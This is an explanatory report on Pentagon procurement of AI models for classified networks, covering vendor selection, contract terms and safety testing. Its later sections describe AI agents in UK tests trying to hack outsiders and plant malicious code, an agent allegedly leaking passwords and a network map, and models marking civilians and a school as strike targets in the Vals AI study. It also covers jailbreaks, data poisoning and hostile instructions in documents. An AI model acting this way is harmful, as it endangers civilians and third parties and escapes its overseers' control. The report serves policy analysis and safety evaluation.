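# How defence agencies buy AI for classified systems: vendor choice, safety tests and contract terms

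## Classified networks, AI vendors and the events of 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, buys large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from companies that also sell them to the public. Some of these models help its staff with office work, while others run on classified networks, which are closed and hold the military's secrets. The department has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, although only Congress can officially change its name.

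In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to four American companies: Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). By the autumn of 2026 it had excluded Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use, and it was replacing Claude on its classified systems with competing models. Most of the contracts are not public, so outsiders learn about them from press releases, court rulings, officials' remarks and news reports that often rely on unnamed sources. Press releases are good evidence of when a product launched but not of how well it works.

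### Networks and Impact Levels

A classified network is a government computer network cleared to hold Secret or Top Secret information and cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon's best-known networks are NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. Both are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

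IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises an investigation published by WIRED magazine on 29 October 2026. A contractor working for the consultancy Accenture had allegedly connected a personal AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself, to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. On an air-gapped network, the agent would have had no route to the website. But Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently once someone had transferred it to a classified one.

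The Pentagon gives cloud services an Impact Level of 2, 4, 5 or 6, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Pentagon's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets out the levels. The level depends on how confidential the information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable.

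Levels 4 and 5 both hold controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The official responsible for the data decides whether it needs the stricter level. Level 5 also holds the unclassified data of "national security systems", the computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The examples for Levels 2 and 4 below come from an older set of slides, DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*.

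| Impact Level | Data | Example | Customers and connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified information | A public website | Any customer, over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | A document marked "For Official Use Only" | Mainly US government bodies and their contractors, often over NIPRNet |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Logistics records that their owner wants to guard more strictly | Federal agencies and their contractors, often over NIPRNet |
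| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A mission plan classified Secret | Federal agencies and their contractors, over SIPRNet or approved private circuits |

DISA's guide covers information only up to the Secret level. Work above that level follows other Pentagon policies, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services for it.

### Why a commercial model needs a separate installation

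When a member of the public asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, the model runs there, and the answer travels back. A user on SIPRNet cannot reach the model over the internet, so it has to run inside the classified environment, on machines that stay there.

DISA requires a provider to build a Level 6 cloud entirely on infrastructure dedicated to that purpose and separate from everything else it runs. Only a provider under contract to a federal agency may offer one. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a companion guide for the military offices that use these services, requires the cloud to either stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. The cloud's administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. The building that houses it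 also needs approval for classified processing, under a DISA rule republished on the website STIG Viewer (2024).

DISA nevertheless expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. A chatbot on a classified network may therefore have much the same capabilities as the public version, but with different hardware, different staff and its own approvals. New versions reach classified users later than the public because someone has to bring them onto the network.

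A developer without such facilities can go through a company that has them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises that its DISA authorization is reusable and shortens the time a military office needs to approve a system built on its cloud. AWS has an interest in making this claim, but DISA's guide partly supports it. Under the guide, software that runs on another company's authorized infrastructure inherits that infrastructure's compliance with the security rules. The software still needs its own assessment.

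Claude reached classified networks through third-party providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, a February 2026 article relaying Reuters reporting. The military used it in software such as the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir makes for analysing intelligence and targets.

The practical obstacles remained late in 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of them in a memorandum summarised in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study is to cover the facilities and computing equipment that vendors need, how they get accounts and network access, and how they reach customers' data across separate classified networks. Michael also wants to know whether one approval could serve several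 military departments and intelligence organisations.

### Terms used for models and contracts

A *developer* is a company that trains a model, such as the four named above. A *vendor* is a company that sells a model to the government, and may be the developer or a reseller. When military staff used Claude inside Palantir's software, Anthropic was the developer and Palantir was the vendor.

A *usage policy* is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its model. It binds customers, but they can still break it. A *safeguard* is a technical measure that limits what the model does, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers before the user sees them. A contract can relax one without removing the other. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply ChatGPT for unclassified Pentagon work, the parties lifted many of the usual restrictions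 on use but kept some safeguards.

A *refusal* occurs when a model declines to carry out a request. In the litigation over Claude, the government gave the court evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems the court cited.

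A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model behaves harmfully, whether people can manipulate it, or whether it makes errors that matter for its intended use. An Impact Level, by contrast, concerns data protection, so a chatbot can hold a Level 5 accreditation and still invent a regulation.

Three more phrases come from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A *red line* is a use that a developer says it will not permit; Anthropic's were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Any lawful use*, also written "all lawful purposes", is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Pentagon officials argue that US law already sets the limits and that companies need not add their own. A *supply chain risk designation* is a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from the work its contractors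 do for it.

### GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work

GenAI.mil is a web portal where Pentagon staff use commercial AI models for unclassified tasks. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. In its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), the Pentagon certified every tool on the portal for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. Google Cloud (2025) described the product as supporting agencies' unclassified work. Michael promised the same day that 3 million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to the military technology news site DefenseScoop (2025).

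The opening surprised many of those people. A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and at least one senior army official and their colleagues wondered whether hackers had put it there. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, recounts the episode from DefenseScoop's reporting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared up the doubt in a memorandum saying he expected every member of the department to log in and use AI daily.

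Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would go live that month, and OpenAI announced its plans on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Neither product went live until the end of August. In June, an OpenAI official still expected to deploy in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

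On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal, both at Impact Level 5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) attributes Claude's absence to the dispute over Anthropic's red lines. The Pentagon attributes Grok for Government to "Starshield AI", while other 2026 sources name xAI or SpaceXAI as the company behind Grok.

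The Pentagon intended the tools for routine work. It proposed ChatGPT Mil for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for tasks such as market research before a purchase. An anonymous official in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained that the portal lagged well behind commercial tools. The official could not build agents on it or connect it to an email inbox, and claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Another official was content and had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Two anonymous opinions are weak evidence about 3 million potential users, though the first official did describe specific missing functions.

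When the Pentagon announced Grok's arrival, it claimed more than 1.7 million unique users since December 2025, MeriTalk reported. It had already claimed over one million in February, in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, so the first two months brought in more people than the next six. Both figures are the Pentagon's own, and they count individual users without showing how often anyone came back. Because Gemini was the only model available until 31 August, the 1.7 million are in effect Gemini users, and the figure does not measure demand for ChatGPT or Grok.

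GenAI.mil is an unclassified portal whose models are accredited for Level 5, which excludes classified data. A model's appearance on the portal is no evidence that it also runs on SIPRNet or JWICS. Vincent points out that the portal and the classified systems differ in suppliers, security levels and installation methods.

Press reports often blur the distinction between classified and unclassified networks. In January 2026, Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* said Grok was about to join Google's model, Gemini, "inside the Pentagon network", then quoted Hegseth's promise of leading models on "every unclassified and classified network". A reader could easily conclude that Gemini was already on classified networks. But a month later, Claude was still the only one of these chatbots on those networks, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI said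 it would need a separate agreement to offer its model there.

### Chronology

- July 2025: Anthropic signs a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million; Google, OpenAI and xAI also receive awards of up to that amount in 2025.
- By February 2026: Claude is in use on classified networks through third-party providers, ahead of its competitors.
- February 2026: xAI reaches a deal to supply Grok for classified systems.
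- February 2026: talks with Anthropic break down; President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth says that he will designate it a supply chain risk.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth makes the formal determination against Anthropic, under two separate laws.
- May 2026: the Pentagon makes further agreements with technology companies for AI on classified networks.
- 27 August 2026: a federal district court in California rules the designation under one of the two laws unlawful, as recorded in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.
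- 10 September 2026: Michael tells reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems has moved from Claude to other models, and that the rest will follow by the end of the month.
- 25 September 2026: a federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other law by two votes to one; Anthropic has since challenged the ruling, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted on 13 November.
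- 27 October 2026: Michael orders the study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, to begin by 26 November and end within 12 months unless he extends it.

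## How the Pentagon selects AI vendors

The Pentagon picked its AI suppliers in two rounds. In June and July 2025 it signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with a larger group of companies for classified networks. It has published the companies' names and, for the 2025 round, the dollar amounts. How it compared the companies is mostly unknown.

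### Other transaction agreements

The 2025 awards are *other transaction agreements*, which US law defines mainly as agreements other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Most of the rules for ordinary government contracts therefore do not apply to them. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes them as flexible but legally binding. In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer such agreements for research and prototypes where he judged them appropriate.

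Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, sets the rules for military prototypes. A project must first count as a prototype, which is defined broadly and includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot already on sale to the public can qualify if the military tries it on new work.

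The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a non-profit research institution takes a significant part in it.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

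PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, an unofficial copy of the law with a summary, describes nontraditional contractors as firms that do not usually do defence work. They need not be small. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a private website that republishes federal procurement data, lists OpenAI as a large business and a significant nontraditional participant. The page lists no outside funding, so OpenAI's agreement appears to rest on the company's nontraditional status rather than on cost sharing.

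Officials must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". The section sets no minimum number of bidders and no method for comparing them.

Larger projects need approval from more senior officials. If the Pentagon expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the project meets one of the four conditions and that this type of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find this type of agreement essential to "critical national security objectives", and the Pentagon must notify Congress 30 days in advance. Each of the 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, which put it in the $100 million to $500 million range, while a single agreement worth $800 million would have required notice to Congress.

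Federal procurement ethics rules still apply, and the head of Congress's audit office can usually examine a company's records if its agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. The law exempts some companies with no recent history of government audits, and the contracting office can waive the access requirement.

The Pentagon can give a company a production contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and judges that the company completed the prototype successfully. If the production contract will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must justify it in writing and notify Congress when making the award. The original call for proposals need not have mentioned production, so a company that skipped a small prototype competition could unknowingly miss its chance at a much larger contract.

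### How an ordinary contract differs

| | Ordinary competed contract | Prototype other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Any qualified bidder, unless the agency reserves the work for a group such as small businesses | A company whose project meets one of the four conditions |
| Competition | Open by default; an agency needs a legal justification to skip it | Required "to the maximum extent practicable" |
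| Cost accounting standards | Apply to many large contracts | OpenAI's agreement is exempt |
| Later production | Usually a new competition, or a justification for skipping it | Can go to the same company without a new competition |

The War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), one of the Pentagon's daily lists of awards, includes both competitive and single-supplier contracts. For maintenance work at an Air Force base in Oklahoma, the Pentagon said it had held a competition and received four offers. For support of a laser detection system, it said it had approached only one supplier and cited the law that allowed this. The entries for three of the AI agreements give neither the number of offers nor a reason for limiting competition.

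HigherGov's page for OpenAI describes the award as "competed" through a "program solicitation", a type of call for proposals, but lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". Its pages for the agreements with Anthropic (HQ08832590014), Google (HQ08832590013) and a company called AIQ Phase (HQ08832590015) also describe them as competed. It is unclear how many other companies, if any, bid against the four winners. This could matter later, because the Pentagon can skip a competition for production only if it held one for the prototype.

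### The money in the 2025 agreements

OpenAI's agreement came first, in June 2025. DefenseScoop reported that, a day after the Pentagon announced it, an official said more partnerships would follow. The other three came on 14 July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) named Anthropic, Google and xAI. The daily list of awards for that date has AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco instead of xAI. Its award matches the others in date, amount and wording, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

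The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each agreement, the figure news reports usually give as the agreement's value. When it made the awards, it committed $1,999,998 to each of the four companies, or 1% of that maximum.

The sum committed to OpenAI had barely changed by 31 March 2026, when the entry that HigherGov republishes was last modified. The contract's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon may be paying for that work through another contract or a classified budget, but the public entry does not show a $200 million purchase.

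The sources also disagree on how long the agreements were meant to last. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, while the Pentagon estimated that the work would take one year and finish in July 2026.

### What the companies agreed to provide

The most detailed evidence comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news organisation The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted. The Intercept disclosed in its reporting that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

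The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements mention refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. These categories are broad, and none of the passages The Intercept quotes specifies a finished product.

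Much of the work involved advising the Pentagon and exchanging information with it. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. They would also forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on using it responsibly.

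The four companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so they were advising a customer on how to buy the kind of product they sell. There is a practical reason to consult them, since few people outside these companies know what their next models will do. But it gives them a say in the Pentagon's plans that rivals outside the programme do not have.

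### Amendments for classified networks

As the programme went on, the Pentagon added work to the agreements and redacted the descriptions of it, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. Talks with Anthropic broke down over one of these extensions, which would have put Claude on classified networks under a direct agreement.

OpenAI's amendment for classified networks is dated 27 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". Under the amendment, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help staff install and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. The Pentagon redacted all of a section titled "System Oversight". It also redacted the text on testing and refining OpenAI's "mission models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI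 for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the two companies have no oversight terms, because the Pentagon had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

The released papers may not all be final, either. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked "draft". Yet OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute one of them, contract modification P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final text. A separate page with both parties' signatures indicates that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 on 6 February.

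The Pentagon avoided the conditions for a production contract by amending an existing agreement. HigherGov still lists OpenAI's agreement as a prototype, more than a month after the parties extended it to classified networks. A prototype can evidently support real operations without the Pentagon first declaring it a success.

Amendments can also add users. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman said OpenAI's agreement did not let intelligence agencies use its models and that such use would require "a follow-on modification".

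### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks. The copy of the announcement in Armed Forces Press' *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (2026) lists these seven companies, as does Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The version on the Pentagon's website, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, also includes Oracle. The Pentagon probably added Oracle within hours, since DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) is dated 1 May, although news sites sometimes revise a story without changing its date.

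The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they do different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, train leading models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services. NVIDIA is best known for the chips that models run on. Reflection is a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public.

The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Impact Level 7 is a label for more sensitive systems and is not among the four levels in DISA's guide. The Pentagon listed the areas of use as warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning administration. It did not publish the agreements' prices, contract numbers, end dates or legal form. OpenAI, Google and xAI could in principle qualify for production contracts based on their 2025 prototypes, but the other five companies were not among the 2025 winners and would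 need another legal basis.

The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that it cannot easily switch. Claude still had no competitor on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026, according to SpaceWar (2026), so the military needed months to move its work to other models after the break with Anthropic.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, suspected another motive. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, she cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections (Warren, 2026). The two aims are compatible, since having eight suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them and strengthens its bargaining position.

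The eight agreements provide fewer than eight alternatives to Claude, because some of the companies mainly supply the computers on which another company's model runs. Warren also asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a particular task, which the announcement does not cover.

### Routes through cloud companies and contractors

Agencies used Claude for national security work through Palantir's software and also through a government version, Claude Gov, on Amazon's cloud, according to *Pentagon awards Anthropic $200 million AI contract for national security*, an Investing.com article about the July 2025 award. Anthropic's first federal deployments had begun more than a year before that award, so the Pentagon was already using Claude in classified work when it selected Anthropic for a prototype.

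OpenAI has a similar path through Microsoft. SiliconANGLE noted that ChatGPT Gov, a version for public agencies, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud and in the separate Azure Government cloud. OpenAI's February agreement also limits its models to "cloud networks", so a company with an approved classified cloud is a natural partner. This may help explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on the May list, though the Pentagon has not published which models each will host.

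Section 4022 also allows the Pentagon to supply a prototype to a different contractor as government equipment, much as it might supply an engine to an aircraft manufacturer. A model that a developer built under its own agreement could then become part of another company's system.

These routes make selection harder for outsiders to follow. The Pentagon may choose Palantir's software for its maps and data tools, with the language model as one component. A public notice may name the contractor without naming the model.

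### Published and inferred criteria

The Pentagon has published no scoring system for either round. Warren, a critic of the policy, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department had chosen the eight companies and whether it had negotiated with others and failed to agree. Her letter is political, but her questions are evidence that even a senator could not find the criteria in the public record. Some of the criteria can be inferred from announcements and the pattern of awards.

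**Capability** is the closest thing to a published criterion. In July 2025 the CDAO justified the awards by saying that frontier companies lead the development of the most advanced models. This fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google better than Reflection, which had no public model for outsiders to judge. The Pentagon may have tested an unreleased model, or it may have valued something other than current performance. Warren asked for the specific criteria behind the choice of Reflection. She also asked whether any official had discussed the choice with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, but did not allege that anyone had.

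**Acceptance of the Pentagon's terms** is the best-supported explanation for the Pentagon's choices in the 2026 round. The department said the May agreements were for "lawful operational use" and praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". Anthropic, which had refused to give up its red lines, was not included. It had won an award in July 2025, and Warren wrote that the Pentagon had previously agreed to those limits. The Pentagon most likely changed its requirements between the two rounds, since Claude was good enough to be in use on classified systems throughout.

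The published DISA guides require **security approval** before a system can run on a classified network. Nobody has published evidence that the Pentagon used this approval to choose between companies. If it did, that would help explain why three large cloud providers are on the May list, but this is an inference.

**Price** probably did little to separate the 2025 winners, because all four received the same ceiling and initial sum. Developers have competed on price elsewhere in government. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced in August 2025 that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Anthropic also made a $1 offer, and in October 2026 it agreed to a 40% discount on usage, according to BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). These offers are for general government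 use, so they are poor evidence of what the Pentagon pays for a classified installation.

The Pentagon clearly wanted to move quickly. It linked the May agreements to its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, and it finished OpenAI's amendment in the same month that the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It is less clear whether it preferred companies that could deliver sooner. OpenAI signed quickly but took until the end of August to get ChatGPT onto even the unclassified GenAI.mil portal.

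### Whether safety results counted

In the 2025 announcement, the CDAO said that frontier companies "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the technology. It applied this general compliment to four very different companies and did not cite a test, score or minimum standard to support it. The wording could lead readers to think that the Pentagon chose the companies partly for their work on safety.

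The contracts include safety work, such as the risk forecasts and Google's seminars, and OpenAI's amendment has a heading for testing and evaluation. But the companies were to do this work after the Pentagon had selected them, so it does not show that they passed a safety test to win the award. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that asking companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest, and she called for independent assessment.

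The Pentagon's announcement of the 2026 round does not mention safety tests. It cites the number of GenAI.mil users, more than 1.3 million at the time, as evidence of success. Warren asked what internal testing the department does to compare the accuracy and soundness of different companies' models, which suggests that the Pentagon had not published such a comparison.

Safety results may have counted in the Pentagon's choice even though its public announcements don't mention them. Its daily notices for ordinary contracts also leave out the factors that officials used to compare bids, and a classified evaluation would not appear in a press release. The 2025 call for proposals and the officials' written reasons for each choice are the documents most likely to show whether safety results counted. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI mentions a solicitation but doesn't link to one.

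## What safety tests measure and what a failure shows

A model can do well on one safety test and badly on another, because the tests measure different things. The tests that matter most here measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, can be manipulated by hostile inputs or poisoned data, tells users what they want to hear, performs its task accurately, and stays within its instructions when acting as an agent. The consequences of a failure also depend on where the model runs. On a classified network, for example, every user has a security clearance.

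### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal test gives the model requests that it should turn down and measures how often it refuses. Most of these tests concern harmful content. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, includes in that category advice on building weapons or committing crimes such as cyberattacks.

Safety test results depend heavily on the requests, and a model that refuses one kind of harmful request may comply with another. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots by having researchers pose as distressed users whose conversations gradually turned towards violence. Android Authority reported in March 2026 that only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI generally refused to help. Eight months later, Anthropic's models did worst in a test of military targeting by the evaluation company Vals AI.

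Existing tests mostly cover civilian risks. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for military use. According to the news site gentic.news, it has 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and the researchers ran it on 21 commercial models.

A model's failure to refuse a harmful request is less alarming on a classified network than on a public website, because the users have passed background checks and questions about weapons may be part of their job. But a cleared insider could still misuse the model, and someone could use it to help carry out an unlawful order.

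### Resisting manipulation

In a manipulation test, someone tries to make the model break its rules. They may use a *jailbreak*, which is an input that gets past the model's safeguards, or put hostile instructions in a document the model reads. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker plants misleading material in the data a model learns from. In an October 2024 assessment, GAO found that models are especially susceptible to poisoning when developers take training data from public sources.

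Safeguards that stop most users may not stop experts. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

A classified network keeps most outsiders from entering text into the model. But analysts may give it captured documents or intercepted messages, which an adversary could have written to manipulate it. Any effects of poisoned training data would already be in the model when it was installed. Either attack might only cause the model to leave a line out of a summary, and the reader might never notice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such faults can directly affect decisions to use force, even where a human formally remains in control.

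### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. Testers can check for it by asking the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and seeing whether the answer changes. On a classified network, an analyst who suspects that a building is a weapons store might get the model to agree. A commander could then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

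In GenAI.mil's first week, a user asked its chatbot whether a commander could order a second missile strike on two survivors of a strike on a boat, a scenario resembling a real US operation. The chatbot reportedly gave the unwelcome answer that the order would be clearly illegal. Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was* traces the story to a Reddit post and a military source who said they had received a similar answer. This is weak evidence that the chatbot avoids telling users what they want to hear, because the user had not said which answer they wanted.

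### Accuracy on the task

An accuracy test compares a model's answers with known correct answers. For military use, the type of error matters as well as the number. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran models as agents in a simulated conflict and measured, among other things, how often they targeted civilian objects and "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes.

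General-purpose models would probably need extensive training on battlefield data to do combat tasks reliably, and there is no foolproof way to predict where they will go wrong, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* that testing can help the US military use AI in line with the law of armed conflict, which limits who and what a military may attack.

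A good test score may not carry over to real work. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that a model can do acceptably on a fixed benchmark but behave very differently in a targeting operation where staff must process thousands of outputs under pressure. It recommends testing the whole system, including the data, the software and the people. Errors are also harder to catch on a classified network because secrecy limits how many people can notice them.

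### Staying within instructions as an agent

An agent test gives a model a goal, some tools and limits, then records what the model does. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a test by UK government researchers in which models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. The models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities.

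The researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. OpenAI replied that the evaluations used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on the test procedures, so the two sides had different expectations. This makes the result harder to interpret, but it hardly excuses attempts to hack outsiders.

An agent on a classified network could open files its user had no need to see, or change records other people rely on, even without an internet connection. Unlike a chatbot, a manipulated agent can act on a bad answer as well as give one.

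### The Vals AI targeting study

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, tests whether commercial models will help find targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). They asked the models for information that a weapons system could use to decide on strikes, not for the decision itself, which models typically refuse to make.

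For the first experiment, researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and saved images from almost 200 camera positions. The scenes included soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The models had to mark the military targets. The researchers ran nearly 400 simulations, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV republished as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

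Every model marked targets in at least some trials. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, marked at least one target in 79% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71%, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Other models were less likely to mark targets until the researchers told them the scene came from a video game. The table combines figures from Albeu and IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

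| Model | Marked at least one target, ordinary instructions | Marked at least one target, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 82% |

In these percentages, a model that marked only a tank counts the same as one that marked an ambulance, so GPT-6 Astra's 92% does not measure how often it chose civilians. Vals AI separately found that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

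In the second experiment, models looked at drone images and reported whether people were visible. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw the result. Most models continued after seeing casualties. Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, whom the simulation then struck, before it declined to go on and wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner". In one run that Vals AI illustrates, GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, even though it saw images of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Its 6% score in the first experiment may therefore not show a general unwillingness to help.

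Bloomberg's story and the original Vals AI report differ on where the phrases "not overthink safety" and "just report" came from. Bloomberg attributes them to the researchers' prompts. Vals AI prints nearly identical words as the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the text a model generates before it answers. If Vals AI is right, these two models' own reasoning led them not to stop.

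The third experiment used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Each model had 32 attempts to identify military objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times (69%), and 23 times when the researchers described the task as a game. OpenAI's models never selected it under ordinary instructions, but three of them selected it 9, 11 and 13 times in the game version.

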